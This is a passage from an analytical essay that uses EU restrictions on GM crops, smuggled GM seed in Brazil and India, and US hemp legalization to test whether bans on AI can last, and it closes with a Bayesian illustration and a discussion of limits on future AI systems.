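The French government was the most sensitive in the EU to farming interests, and it was one of the strongest supporters of GM crops, which suggests that farmers were not behind the opposition. In 1996 the Agriculture Ministry approved the sale of insect-resistant maize with the backing of the seed industry and the main farmers' union, though a more radical union protested. Lynch and Vogel report that France was then the only EU country to vote to authorize growing it. In Britain, too, large farming and industrial interests favored GM seed. Lynch and Vogel think the seed would have found a substantial market in Europe if farmers had been able to decide, though perhaps a smaller one than in the United States.

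The Green Party joined the French government after the 1997 election, and its environment minister helped to reverse France's position on GM crops, partly by refusing consent for two products that France had previously approved. The seed was worth about as much to a French maize grower after the election as before it, so its value can't explain the change.

GM crops might well have been restricted even if they had arrived in Europe earlier and been worth more. In 1989 the EU banned growth hormones for cattle, although some European farmers were already using them and European companies made them. Britain, France, Ireland and Denmark opposed the ban because their farmers did, and the manufacturers' trade association opposed it too, but consumer groups won. The hormone makers lost even though they had customers and revenue to defend, which the makers of GM seed in Europe mostly did not.

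These cases count against the idea that Europe restricted GM crops because they were worth little. But the demand-pull argument is about how long restrictions last, so its defenders can accept that public opposition led to Europe's. A gain of a few hundred million dollars a year, divided among farmers, seed companies and consumers, may have been too small to get the restrictions lifted, especially when seed companies could earn far more in the Americas.

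### Slow approval and the mad cow scandal

The EU's procedure gave opponents time to organize. A 1990 directive required companies to get approval for GM crops as a special category, and let every member state object to a product that another had approved. In 1994 a British company applied to sell a GM canola. Britain supported the application within months, and enough member states backed it in February 1995, but disputes over labeling held it up until mid-1997, when the company agreed to label the canola voluntarily. In the United States, regulators decided that existing laws were sufficient and that a crop needed no special treatment just because it was genetically modified. By the time American activists took up the issue in 1999, GM soybeans already covered more than half of the country's soybean land.

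In March 1996, between the vote on the canola and its final approval, the British government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to cattle with BSE (mad cow disease). The government had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and the European Commission had accepted its assurances. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe later the same year. Lynch and Vogel write that it is "impossible to exaggerate" how much the scandal affected European attitudes to GM food. In Britain, the share of people strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 1998.

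But many Europeans distrusted GM food before the scandal broke. Lynch and Vogel report two sets of surveys, one from 1995 and one from the late 1990s:

| Country | Called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, 1995 | Called it a serious risk in food, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

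The questions were not identical, so small changes mean little. But the gap between Europe and the United States was already wide in 1995, and the British figure, which the scandal should have raised most, did not change. BSE may have hardened existing opposition and made politicians more willing to listen to it, but it can't have created most of the distrust.

The effect of slow procedures is easier to see in South America. Hansen and Wingender summarize Dargent and Urteaga's (2019) comparison of three Andean countries. Bolivia and Colombia let companies carry out risk assessments and field trials at the same time, so they authorized GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peruvian law required companies to finish one step before starting the other. By the time a company could have finished both, opposition had grown, and the attempt to bring GM crops to market failed. Hansen and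 Wingender attribute Europe's policy to a similar delay, citing Lynch and Vogel and a 2003 study by Bernauer and Meins.

With only three countries, other differences could explain the result. The Genetic Literacy Project's *On the outside, not looking in* (2024), about Peru's latest refusal to lift its moratorium, notes that the country is the original home of crops such as the potato and that its exporters profit from a reputation for organic and GM-free food. Peru may therefore have had less to gain. Biological diversity alone doesn't convincingly explain the difference, since Colombia is also exceptionally rich in species, yet its farmers planted about 155,000 hectares of GM crops in 2023. Unlike Peru, Bolivia had a large soybean industry with an obvious use for GM seed. The comparison is good evidence that timing mattered, but it doesn't rule out value as a second cause.

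### What people told interviewers and what shops sold

Distrust of GM food could have caused both Europe's restrictions and the crops' low earnings there. The order of events partly supports this. In 1996 the EU had approved imports of GM soybeans and did not yet require labels on food made from them. The German division of Unilever, a large food company, nevertheless canceled an order for 650,000 tons of American soybeans unless the seller could guarantee that none were GM. British supermarkets later removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, attributes the near absence of these crops from European fields to consumers and the market. That explanation suits campaigners, but it also implies that a cultivation ban achieves little, although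 they have fought hard to keep one.

However, supermarkets could refuse GM food even if many of their customers would have bought it. British shops sold a GM tomato paste in the 1990s, but once retailers withdrew it, shoppers who didn't mind GM food could no longer show this by buying it. The head of Iceland, a British frozen food chain that dropped GM soy early, was a member of Greenpeace and gave his own objections as the reason. Supermarkets also had little to lose by dropping GM soy, because it didn't benefit their customers, while a protest outside the store could be expensive. A minority of worried shoppers could therefore have been enough to get GM ingredients removed for everyone.

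Surveys don't show how large that minority was, because respondents don't have to pay more for the alternative. In one survey Lynch and Vogel cite, 61 percent of Britons said they did not want to eat GM food. Some of them would presumably have bought it at a discount, and others would not have read the label.

American sales don't show what informed shoppers would do either. In a Time poll in January 1999, 81 percent of Americans wanted mandatory labels on GM food. By the end of that year, about 60 percent of the food in American grocery stores came from GM seed, according to an estimate that Lynch and Vogel repeat, but only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. Americans were therefore buying GM food mostly without choosing to. If labels had been mandatory, more of them might have avoided it, and GM crops would have earned less there.

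It is hard to define what GM food would have earned in Europe without restrictions, because the answer depends on whether it was labeled. A labeling rule doesn't keep a product out of a market, so it isn't a restriction in the sense used here. GM food's unrestricted value is low if labels let distrustful shoppers avoid it, and higher if they buy it unknowingly. Both are values in an open market, but they could differ enormously.

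Restriction and labeling may also have produced some of the distrust. Many people reasonably take a special approval procedure as a sign of special danger, and a label can look like a warning. By 2001 European shops sold hardly any GM food, so Europeans had little chance to get used to it. But restriction and labeling can't be the main source of the distrust, because the 1995 survey found it before either the labels or the moratorium existed. Companies couldn't easily remove the distrust through advertising, either. Monsanto spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998, and the share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44 to 51 percent during the campaign. The budget was small and opinion might have worsened anyway, but the result gives little reason to think that a bigger budget would have won people over.

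### The EU's new law on gene-edited plants

On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a law that loosens its rules for some genetically engineered plants, which gives a recent test of what influences its legislators. The law covers plants made with new genomic techniques, mostly forms of gene editing that change a plant's DNA at a chosen place. It entered into force on July 16 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, and the old GM rules cover these plants until then, according to the European Commission. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government has challenged the law in the EU's Court of Justice and that German organic breeders and others have challenged it in the EU's General Court.

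The law divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Once authorities verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like any conventional plant. Seed bags will need a label, but food will not, and organic farmers may not use the seed. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2. They stay under the GM rules, and member states may still forbid farmers to grow them.

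The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) gives no relief to crops with genes from species they could not be crossed with, which include nearly all the GM crops now on the market. Its stated reasons are that such plants might carry specific risks and that nothing indicates a need to change the rules for them. It also excludes from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide, which EUbusiness reports Parliament asked for.

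Expected value was clearly one motive for the law. Its preamble lists benefits such as higher yields and resistance to disease and drought, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) adds farmers' competitiveness and less dependence on imports. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the law a "landmark decision" (Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*), and a coalition of 30 farming and food organizations also welcomed it (ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026)). As with the American proposal to allow supersonic flight over land, legislators acted on hopes for products that earned nothing in their own market at the time.

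But if earnings had been the main consideration, the EU would probably have started with the traits that have already made money. Weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance account for almost everything GM crops have earned in thirty years, and the law keeps both out of the easier category. The official reasons are that weeds can become resistant and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. But according to the law's own preamble, weeds can become resistant however breeders produce the plant, so that risk alone doesn't explain why edited plants face stricter rules than conventionally bred ones with the same trait.

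A defender of demand pull could reply that those traits were never worth much in Europe, and that farmers saved their effort for traits that would be valuable there, such as disease resistance. This is plausible and fits the small gains in Jackson and Anderson's model. But it would mean that European farmers place a higher value on edited crops they have never grown than on GM maize, which has worked in Spain since 1998.

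The change in technique explains the shape of the law better than low value does. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered newer forms of gene editing. Regulators then had to enforce a distinction that laboratories sometimes can't detect, because an edited plant may have the same DNA as one that arose naturally. Laboratories can usually detect genes from unrelated species, so the rules remained enforceable for the old GM crops. The plants that the EU freed are roughly those that inspectors can't tell from natural ones, rather than those of high value.

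Changed opinion is the hardest of the three motives to judge. GMWatch's *Review 606* links the industry's recent success to Brexit and the rise of the far right, but acknowledges that the industry has still not rolled back the restrictions on older GM crops. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reports that 18 member states with about 66 percent of the EU's population backed the text in December 2025, just above the required 65 percent. If opinion about genetic engineering had changed broadly, the majority should have been larger, and the restrictions on older crops would probably have been eased somewhat too.

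## Illegal use and lifted restrictions as tests of demand

When people break a ban, or a government lifts it, we can see some of the demand that the ban had hidden. How much illegal planting reveals depends on the size of the risk that farmers take. Suppose a farmer would lose a crop worth $100,000 if inspectors found forbidden seed in it, and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they will. The expected loss is

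0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000

so a farmer who plants the seed anyway presumably expects to gain at least $2,000 from it. If all the neighbors are planting it too and the police leave them alone, the chance might drop to 0.1 percent, and planting would show only that the seed is worth more than $100. The first people to break a ban therefore reveal more about a technology's value than those who join in later.

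Illegal use can test demand only for technologies that people can hide, which rules out supersonic airliners and nuclear power stations. Soybean seed is ideal because a farmer can keep part of the harvest and sow it the next year without buying more seed.

### Smuggled soybeans in Brazil

In June 1999 a Brazilian federal judge prohibited the planting and sale of GM soybeans until the government had set rules on safety and labeling. Monsanto appealed and lost, according to a timeline by Borges (2004). But farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, were already growing the beans from seed smuggled in from Argentina. Dawn's newspaper report *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting* says that farmers in one district had heard about good yields in Argentina, so a group of them went there and brought back seed to test. By the 2002/03 season GM soybeans covered practically all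 of the district's 66,000 hectares of soy.

Estimates of Brazil's illegal GM soybean crop are fairly consistent, though illegal crops are hard to count. In March 2003 the Agriculture Ministry estimated that about 6 million of Brazil's 49 million tons of soybeans, or 12 percent, were GM, with most of them coming from Rio Grande do Sul (Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003)). In December a news report carried by eFeedLink (2003) put the national share at 10 to 20 percent. Within Rio Grande do Sul the share was about 80 percent, according to Dawn.

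The authorities tried to enforce the ban. In February 2003 federal police were taking samples from farm cooperatives in Rio Grande do Sul (Sandri 2003, *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy*). Six weeks later the federal government gave in and allowed farmers to sell that year's GM harvest within Brazil. Borges attributes the decision to the amount of illegal soy in the state, which officials could no longer deny. The permission covered only 2003, but by October the government had also legalized planting for the next season, and a 2005 law created a permanent approval process for GM crops.

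This demand pull came from users rather than from a profitable company. In the earlier model, technology A stays restricted because the restriction cuts its maker's earnings. Brazil's ban stopped Monsanto from selling its soybeans there, but it barely reduced what farmers in the south gained from them. To enforce the ban, the government would have had to destroy or confiscate about an eighth of the national soybean harvest. A ban that people can easily evade may therefore not be self-sustaining in the way the model describes.

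The smuggling is much weaker evidence of what Monsanto would have earned. Farmers liked the beans because the crop needed only one spraying of weedkiller, but they were paying no royalties, and Dawn reports that they were worried when Monsanto said it would demand them. Some would presumably have planted less at the full price. The later planters also took little risk. One farmer who had grown the beans illegally for four years said that "everybody around here was doing it" (eFeedLink's *Brazil Legalization of GM Soy Arouses Both Good & Bad Remarks* (2003)).

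The seed did not clearly benefit the state as a whole, either. According to *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*, Rio Grande do Sul suffered heavy export losses, while the northern and central regions grew much more conventional soy and increased their exports sixfold between 1996 and 2004. Those regions had plenty of empty land, so their growth may have had little to do with GM-free sales. But the losses in the south fit the earlier argument that a seed can be profitable for each farmer but not for farmers as a group.

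### Unapproved cotton in Gujarat

India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, had not approved any GM crop when it learned in October 2001 that farmers in the western state of Gujarat were growing about 10,000 hectares of insect-resistant cotton (Times of India's *GM cotton in Gujarat alarms regulatory body* (2001)). A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had sold them the seed. The committee ordered the state authorities to uproot the standing crop, according to a government statement from the Press Information Bureau (2001).

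Narendra Modi, then Gujarat's new chief minister and later prime minister, said he refused to act against the farmers. He recalled telling the environment ministry that it "would first have to arrest me" (GMWatch's *Gujarat's chief minister "BT" crazy* (2004)). The regulator approved insect-resistant cotton in 2002.

The evidence that illegal planting forced the government to approve the crop is weaker for India than for Brazil. Modi is the hero of his own account. Monsanto's Indian partner had also been working toward approval since the mid-1990s, so the regulator might have approved the cotton at about the same time anyway. The illegal crop covered 10,000 hectares, a tiny fraction of India's cotton land. Its discovery probably made further delay look pointless, since the cotton was already in the fields, but we can't tell how much delay it prevented.

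It is also unclear how many of the farmers meant to break the law. In Bunsha's *A can of boll worms*, a farmer says that a shopkeeper suggested the seed and that he learned what it was from television, after officials had threatened to burn the crop. Farmers like him didn't know they were taking a risk, so the calculation above doesn't apply to them. Others wanted the insect-resistance gene. Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India* describes 25 to 30 Gujarat farmers who traveled 800 miles in May 2001, before the regulator knew about the crop, to have a laboratory check whether their seed contained the gene. They were delighted with the results.

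Legal approval did not end the illegal trade. The Press Information Bureau's *GEAC gives its approval for largescale trial of RCH 2 Bt cotton* records that the regulator was still concerned about illegal production in Gujarat in 2003. According to an article reposted by GMWatch, 55,000 farmers sowed GM cotton on more than 42,000 hectares in one year after approval, and many were unhappy with it. If farmers preferred unapproved seed because it was cheaper or suited their fields better, then even after legalization, sales of approved seed understated demand for the trait.

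### Why European farmers did not do the same

European farmers have planted far less forbidden GM seed than Brazilian farmers did, although a French farmer could have driven to Spain to buy some. The simplest explanation is that the seed was not worth much outside the areas with corn borers, and that the farmers with the most to gain were in Spain, where planting it was legal.

There are other explanations, though. Maize is usually grown from hybrid seed, and grain saved from a hybrid crop makes poor seed, so a farmer growing GM maize illegally would need a supplier every year. The Gujarat cotton was also a hybrid, but a seed company was willing to supply it. European farmers may also have been more afraid of punishment, especially if they depended on farm subsidies, and many of their customers refused GM grain. Illegal growers in Rio Grande do Sul and Gujarat were numerous enough, or had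 enough political support, to make enforcement difficult, but a French farmer acting alone would have had neither numbers nor political support.

So the lack of smuggling is modest evidence that existing GM maize was worth little in most of Europe. It is not evidence about traits that companies might have developed for European farms, because there were no seeds with those traits to smuggle.

### Hemp after legalization

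US hemp is a good test of what happens when a long ban ends. Hemp is the same species as marijuana but contains very little THC, the compound that makes people high. Farmers can grow it for fiber, grain, or its flowers, which contain cannabinoids such as THC and cannabidiol (CBD). The United States generally prohibited growing hemp from 1970 until 2018 (Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025)), apart from state pilot programs that began in 2014.

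Supporters of legalizing hemp hoped for large gains. In *Can hemp become a 60 million acre crop and billion dollar industry?*, Roseboro (2018) interviewed an Iowa farmer who expected hemp to revitalize America. In *Why the U.S. Cannabis Industry May Witness a $20 Billion Boom*, Dobush (2018) reported that legal hemp could help the industry grow from $800 million to $20 billion by 2022.

Economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had been much less hopeful while the ban was still in force. USDA's *Industrial Hemp in the United States* (2000) estimated demand from imports, which were legal. American farmers could have grown all the hemp fiber, yarn and fabric imported in 1999 on less than 2,000 acres, or on 250,000 acres if hemp had also replaced imported linen. The economists expected demand to stay near the bottom of that range because the United States had no thriving textile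 flax industry, even though flax, the source of linen, was legal to grow. They predicted "small, thin markets" for hemp fiber and seed.

Farmers reported planting 146,065 acres of hemp in 2019 (Mark, Shepherd and colleagues, *Economic Viability of Industrial Hemp in the United States* (2020)). In 2022 they planted only 28,314 acres, and the crop was worth $238 million, 71 percent less than the year before (USDA, *National Hemp Report* (2023)). The market has since recovered, with 49,267 acres and a crop worth $739 million in 2025, but almost all of that value comes from flowers. The table uses figures for outdoor crops from USDA's *National Hemp Report* (2026). Some fields produced more than one product, so the acres add up to more than the total harvested.

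| Product | Acres harvested, 2025 | Crop value | Value per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16,880 | $574 million | $34,000 |
| Seed for planting | 3,537 | $49.7 million | $14,100 |
| Fiber | 21,693 | $13.5 million | $620 |
| Grain | 7,515 | $8.1 million | $1,080 |

With greenhouse production included, flowers earned 89 percent of the total, and fiber and grain together earned 3 percent. The area harvested for fiber was about eleven times the low figure from 2000 but less than a tenth of the high one. The USDA economists were roughly right about fiber, using only imports and a comparison with flax. But their forecast covered only fiber and seed, so it left out flowers, which earned most of the money.

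### Did the ban ruin the fiber business?

The American hemp industry did not return as soon as growing hemp was permitted again in 2014. Fiber's poor sales don't prove that the ban was harmless, because American farmers had forgotten how to grow the crop. Mark and colleagues found that growers in the pilot programs had trouble getting seed, pesticides, credit and basic information, and that foreign producers were already well established.

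But the earlier history suggests that the ban was not the main problem. Steamships had reduced the need for hemp rigging and canvas, and manufacturers had switched to cotton and cheaper imported fibers. By 1933 American farmers were growing just 140 acres of hemp. Congress did not pass its first restrictive law, a tax on cannabis, until 1937. When Japan cut off imported fibers during the Second World War, the government encouraged farmers to grow hemp, and they planted 146,200 acres in 1943. By 1951, with imports available again and synthetic fibers spreading, they were growing only 1,140 acres. This is what we would expect if hemp fiber was worth little whenever buyers had substitutes.

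Canada's legalization of hemp in 1998 provides another test of demand. Within a year, its farmers had grown 35,000 acres, apparently more than the market could absorb. USDA's economists noted that the head of the country's largest processor complained of "one hell of a glut".

Flowers are harder to interpret. Before legalization, drug trials had shown that CBD could treat epilepsy, so part of the crop's value was new. If Congress had lifted the ban in 1990, flowers might have earned almost nothing for years. The proposed end of the US overland ban raises the same problem. Companies blamed the 2022 slump on the Food and Drug Administration, which had refused to issue rules for CBD products (Marijuana Moment's *USDA report shows major decline for hemp industry in 2022* (2023)). If they were right, part of the restriction remained after the repeal. But oversupply is also a plausible cause, because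 so many farmers had entered the market at once.

The USDA figures can't show whether the $20 billion forecast was wrong. As HempToday's *USDA report shows only small 'true hemp' core left* (2026) points out, they measure what farmers receive and leave out processing and finished goods. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, now values the market for hemp cannabinoid products at more than $30 billion. The group has an incentive to give a high number, but shops clearly sell these products for far more than farmers get for the flowers.

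### A new ban on the products that sold

Congress is now restricting the profitable part of the industry again. The 2018 law limited hemp to 0.3 percent THC by dry weight. A heavy gummy or a canned drink can meet that limit and still contain enough THC to make people high, so companies could sell such products legally. In November 2025 Congress passed a new limit of 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. A single 5-milligram gummy has more than twelve times that amount.

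A federal ban on hemp products with cannabinoids that the cannabis plant can't make naturally took effect on November 12, 2026 (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). Most of the other limits are due to follow on December 11, after a one-month delay (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). Hemp grown for fiber, grain or seed oil will stay legal. The Hemp Roundtable says the limits would eliminate 95 percent of hemp cannabinoid products.

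The industry is still fighting the ban. Angell (2026) reported on December 4, in *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*, that two senators had rewritten a bill that would replace the ban with regulation, and that time was running out to attach it to a larger funding bill. Fourteen Republican senators have urged President Trump to oppose any further delay of the ban.

This is awkward for the demand-pull argument, because Congress has left alone the hemp products that earn very little and turned against the ones that earn the most. The industry had seven years of legal sales in which to gain customers and money, but so far it has won only a month's delay, though it may yet win more. People buy many of these products because they are intoxicating, and other people want to ban them for the same reason. Their intoxicating effect therefore leads to both restriction and high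 value, whereas the shock waves from a supersonic aircraft lead to restriction and low value.

### What zero sales could have meant

Around 2000, farmers could not legally earn anything by growing hemp commercially in the United States or GM soybeans in Brazil. The soybeans were so useful that farmers smuggled them in and the government eventually allowed them. Hemp fiber is still a tiny business more than a decade after American farmers could start growing hemp again, while hemp flowers, under the same repeal, became worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. So when nobody has tested a restriction by breaking or lifting it, we can't tell from low earnings alone whether the technology is worthless or the restriction is working.

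We also can't tell from these cases which outcome is more common. There are only a few, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened. Reporters wrote about Brazil's soybeans because most of a state's crop was being grown from smuggled seed. If a few farmers tried a forbidden seed, found it useless and went back to their old one, probably nobody reported it.

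## What the two cases can tell us about restrictions on AI

People who expect restrictions on AI to fail usually reason from three premises:

1. When a technology earns a lot, the people who profit from it press governments to lift any restriction on it.
2. Past restrictions lasted only on technologies of low value.
3. AI is highly valuable.

They conclude that restrictions on AI will not last.

Reverse causation weakens the premise that technologies restricted in the past had little value. If value means what a technology earned while restricted, the premise is close to a truism, because an effective restriction lowers earnings. It would lower AI's earnings too, however much AI earns today. To support the conclusion about AI, the premise has to hold for what the technologies would have earned without restrictions.

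Reverse causation doesn't undermine the premise that earnings create pressure against restrictions. Brazil's soybean growers had a lot to gain from GM seed, and their government gave in to them. But such pressure can fail, as it has for American car makers who want to sell directly to the public and, so far, for sellers of intoxicating hemp products. Without the premise about past restrictions, the argument supports only a forecast that restrictions on AI will face strong opposition.

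### Who expects restrictions on AI to fail

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is a prominent statement of the forecast. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain at all. He thinks AI can make trillions of dollars a year, and that so much money is making even the simplest rules hard to establish. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) takes him to mean that the money will tempt leaders to play down the risks.

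Amodei has an interest in concluding that nobody can stop AI, since that belief helps to justify building it. But he has also campaigned for rules on his own industry, and his forecast draws on seeing policymakers reject them rather than on the history of older technologies. Doubts about past restrictions therefore weaken his argument less than they weaken versions that rely on that history. He also argues that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. Yet he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, and writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". Chip makers would profit from those sales, so he seems to accept that a restriction on a lucrative AI product can hold for a few years when a government thinks its security is at stake.

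Barnett and colleagues rely more on history. They dismiss nuclear power because it had substitutes at similar prices, and say the true test is nuclear weapons, which nothing can replace and which many countries built despite efforts to limit them.

Both examples are weaker than they look. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new ones. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which helped keep nuclear power uncompetitive. If so, the restriction is partly responsible for the prices that Barnett and colleagues use to explain why it lasted. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have them, and Verfassungsblog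 reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Nuclear weapons did spread, but much less than we would expect if no country could do without them.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting deliberately as a whole. That could happen, but we can't tell from past restrictions whether it will.

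The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman makes a similar forecast in his book *The Coming Wave*, writing that for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI "proliferation is the default". Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that a technology can spread eventually and still arrive very late. One of Suleyman's own examples is the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727. Harrison also considers electricity a poor guide, because individual tinkerers developed it, whereas a handful of very large companies build the leading AI models. This difference could make AI easier or harder to restrict, since a few large companies are easier to regulate than many tinkerers but also much better at lobbying.

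One reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* objected that none of Harrison's examples of restraint involved companies that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. In reply, Harrison cited nuclear power in Germany. A 2010 law let nuclear plants there run for longer, which was expected to bring their owners about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government soon reversed course and phased the plants out between 2011 and 2023. Some of the owners sued for billions. This is a better counterexample to the forecast than supersonic flight, because the plants were already running and the lost profits belonged to a few companies. It isn't conclusive, because Harrison spent only two to four hours researching each case, and a defender of the forecast can say that Germany had other ways to generate electricity.

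### How far two cases can move the odds

A simple calculation shows how much supersonic flight and GM crops could tell us even if we knew more about them. It compares two claims:

- **D:** restrictions last only on technologies whose unrestricted value is low.
- **L:** a restriction that comes early and covers most of the market can last whatever the technology would have earned.

Suppose D and L seem equally likely before we look at any cases. We then compare how probable each finding would be if D were true with how probable it would be if L were true. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

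If D is true, a technology under a lasting restriction is certain to have low observed value, because it would earn little even without the restriction. If L is true, we should still expect low observed value about 90 percent of the time, because the restriction holds earnings down. Low observed value is therefore almost as likely under L as under D, so it is only weak evidence for D over L.

Good estimates of unrestricted value would be more informative. If D is true, they should come out low 95 percent of the time, with the other 5 percent allowing for mistakes and odd exceptions. If L is true, they might come out low only half the time. For two independent cases, we multiply the probabilities, and the updated probability of D is

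P(findings if D) ÷ [P(findings if D) + P(findings if L)]

| What we learn about the two cases | Probability if D is true | Probability if L is true | Updated probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earned little under restriction | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 55% |
| Both would have earned little in open markets | 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 78% |
| One would have earned little, the other a lot | 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 16% |

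So if we know only that both technologies earned little under restriction, the probability of D should rise from 50 to 55 percent, which is too small a change to matter much in a debate about AI. Good evidence that both would have earned little without restrictions would raise it to 78 percent. A single clear case of a valuable technology under a lasting restriction would lower it to 16 percent, even if the other case fitted D perfectly, because D says that restrictions last *only* on technologies of low value.

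The evidence is less clear than any row of the table. Concorde lost money on ocean routes that the overland ban left open, which suggests that supersonic flight would have been worth little even without the ban, though a private company might have built a better plane. GM crops earn billions where farmers are allowed to grow them, and would probably be worth a lot in some countries that ban them, though not in most of Europe.

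Suppose we judge the supersonic evidence to be three times as likely if unrestricted value was low than if it was high, and the GM evidence to be twice as likely if it was high. For supersonic flight, the relative likelihoods are then

- if D is true: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9
- if L is true: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

and for GM crops they are

- if D is true: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05
- if L is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

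Multiplying gives 3.05 for D and 3 for L, so the two cases almost cancel out and leave D at 50 percent. Even a reader who was certain that supersonic flight would have earned little, and who had no view about GM crops, should raise D only to 66 percent.

The result also depends on how often inventions earn little in general. Most never earn much, so even if L is true, perhaps 80 percent of restricted technologies would have earned little in open markets. In that case, learning that both supersonic flight and GM crops would have earned little raises the probability of D to 59 percent instead of 78.

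People discuss these two cases because they are famous and seem to support an argument, so they are also not a random sample. AI Impacts lists GM crops as a plausible case of people resisting a valuable technology, but it had not investigated that case when it last updated the list in 2023.

A forecaster could make the weaker claim that a restriction is *less likely* to last when the restricted technology is highly valuable. That seems reasonable, and the histories of supersonic flight and GM crops don't refute it. But estimating how much less likely would require comparing many restrictions, including those that collapsed.

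### AI went on sale first

The best reply to these doubts is that AI's value is already visible. Nobody knows what a supersonic airliner would have earned between New York and Los Angeles, because nobody ever flew one there commercially. By contrast, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later it had about 100 million weekly users, according to a company figure cited in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). Amodei writes that AI companies may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users and that AI now writes nearly all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. The industry reached this size before any broad restriction could limit its growth.

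Verfassungsblog identifies a related difference. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of development and had no profitable uses along the way, and Maas thinks this description fits AI less well or not at all. The maker of a supersonic airliner has to spend billions before the aircraft carries any paying passengers, whereas an AI company can sell one generation of models while it trains the next.

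AI companies can also capture much of the value they create. AI Impacts is unsure whether its own cases, such as geoengineering, show people resisting a strong temptation, mainly because it is unclear who would have captured the value. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. The gains from ending Africa's bans on GM crops would go mostly to small farmers with little political influence, while the gains from AI go partly to some of the richest companies in the world.

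According to this reply, AI companies, like Uber in Virginia, have customers and money to mobilize before officials act. This differs from supersonic flight and makes a lasting ban on today's AI products unlikely, though not impossible. German nuclear plants, American hemp drinks and European cattle hormones were all in use or on sale before governments turned against them, and in each case many people strongly objected to the product itself. Amodei also sees a public backlash against AI developing, though he thinks much of it is aimed at the wrong problems.

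### Products that have earned nothing yet

The reply is much weaker if governments limit future AI systems and leave existing ones on sale. A model that hasn't been trained yet has no users who could complain to their representatives. It is closer to the supersonic business jet, which had optimistic forecasts but no customers.

Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year from its present systems and expects its next ones to add $40 billion. A ban on all AI would threaten all $60 billion, while a limit on new systems would threaten only the expected $40 billion. If a dollar of expected earnings carries a fifth as much political weight as a dollar of current earnings, the pressure against the ban is 20 + 8 = 28, and the pressure against the limit is 8. The limit would also save the company the cost of developing the new systems.

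A fifth may be much too low for AI, since investors have put huge sums into AI companies largely because of what future systems might earn. This is probably the weakest point of the rejoinder. But high expectations didn't prevent Europe from restricting GM crops. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* quotes a description of the early 1990s, when Wall Street and venture capitalists were excited about biotechnology as "a potentially enormous source of profit". Monsanto later gave up on the European market even though it had money from the Americas to keep fighting for it.

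A limit on future systems also soon becomes a limit on existing ones. The same article describes campaigners who in 2023 wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That would have taken almost nothing off the market at the time, but by 2026 it would have meant withdrawing the products that most users rely on. Each new generation turns expected earnings into actual ones, so a government that waits will face a stronger industry.

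Grace questions whether the most dangerous systems are valuable at all. If a kind of AI would probably destroy its own makers along with everyone else, they have no economic reason to build it. A restriction on such systems could therefore last even if D is true. But this protects us only if the makers agree about the danger. A company that wrongly thought its system was safe would value it highly and lobby against restricting it.

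*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that politicians can't easily tell AI companies' promises from the hype around other technologies, so they may not feel much pressure to protect future systems. This argument was more persuasive in 2023, when the article appeared, than it is now that AI products have a record of sales and steady improvement.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

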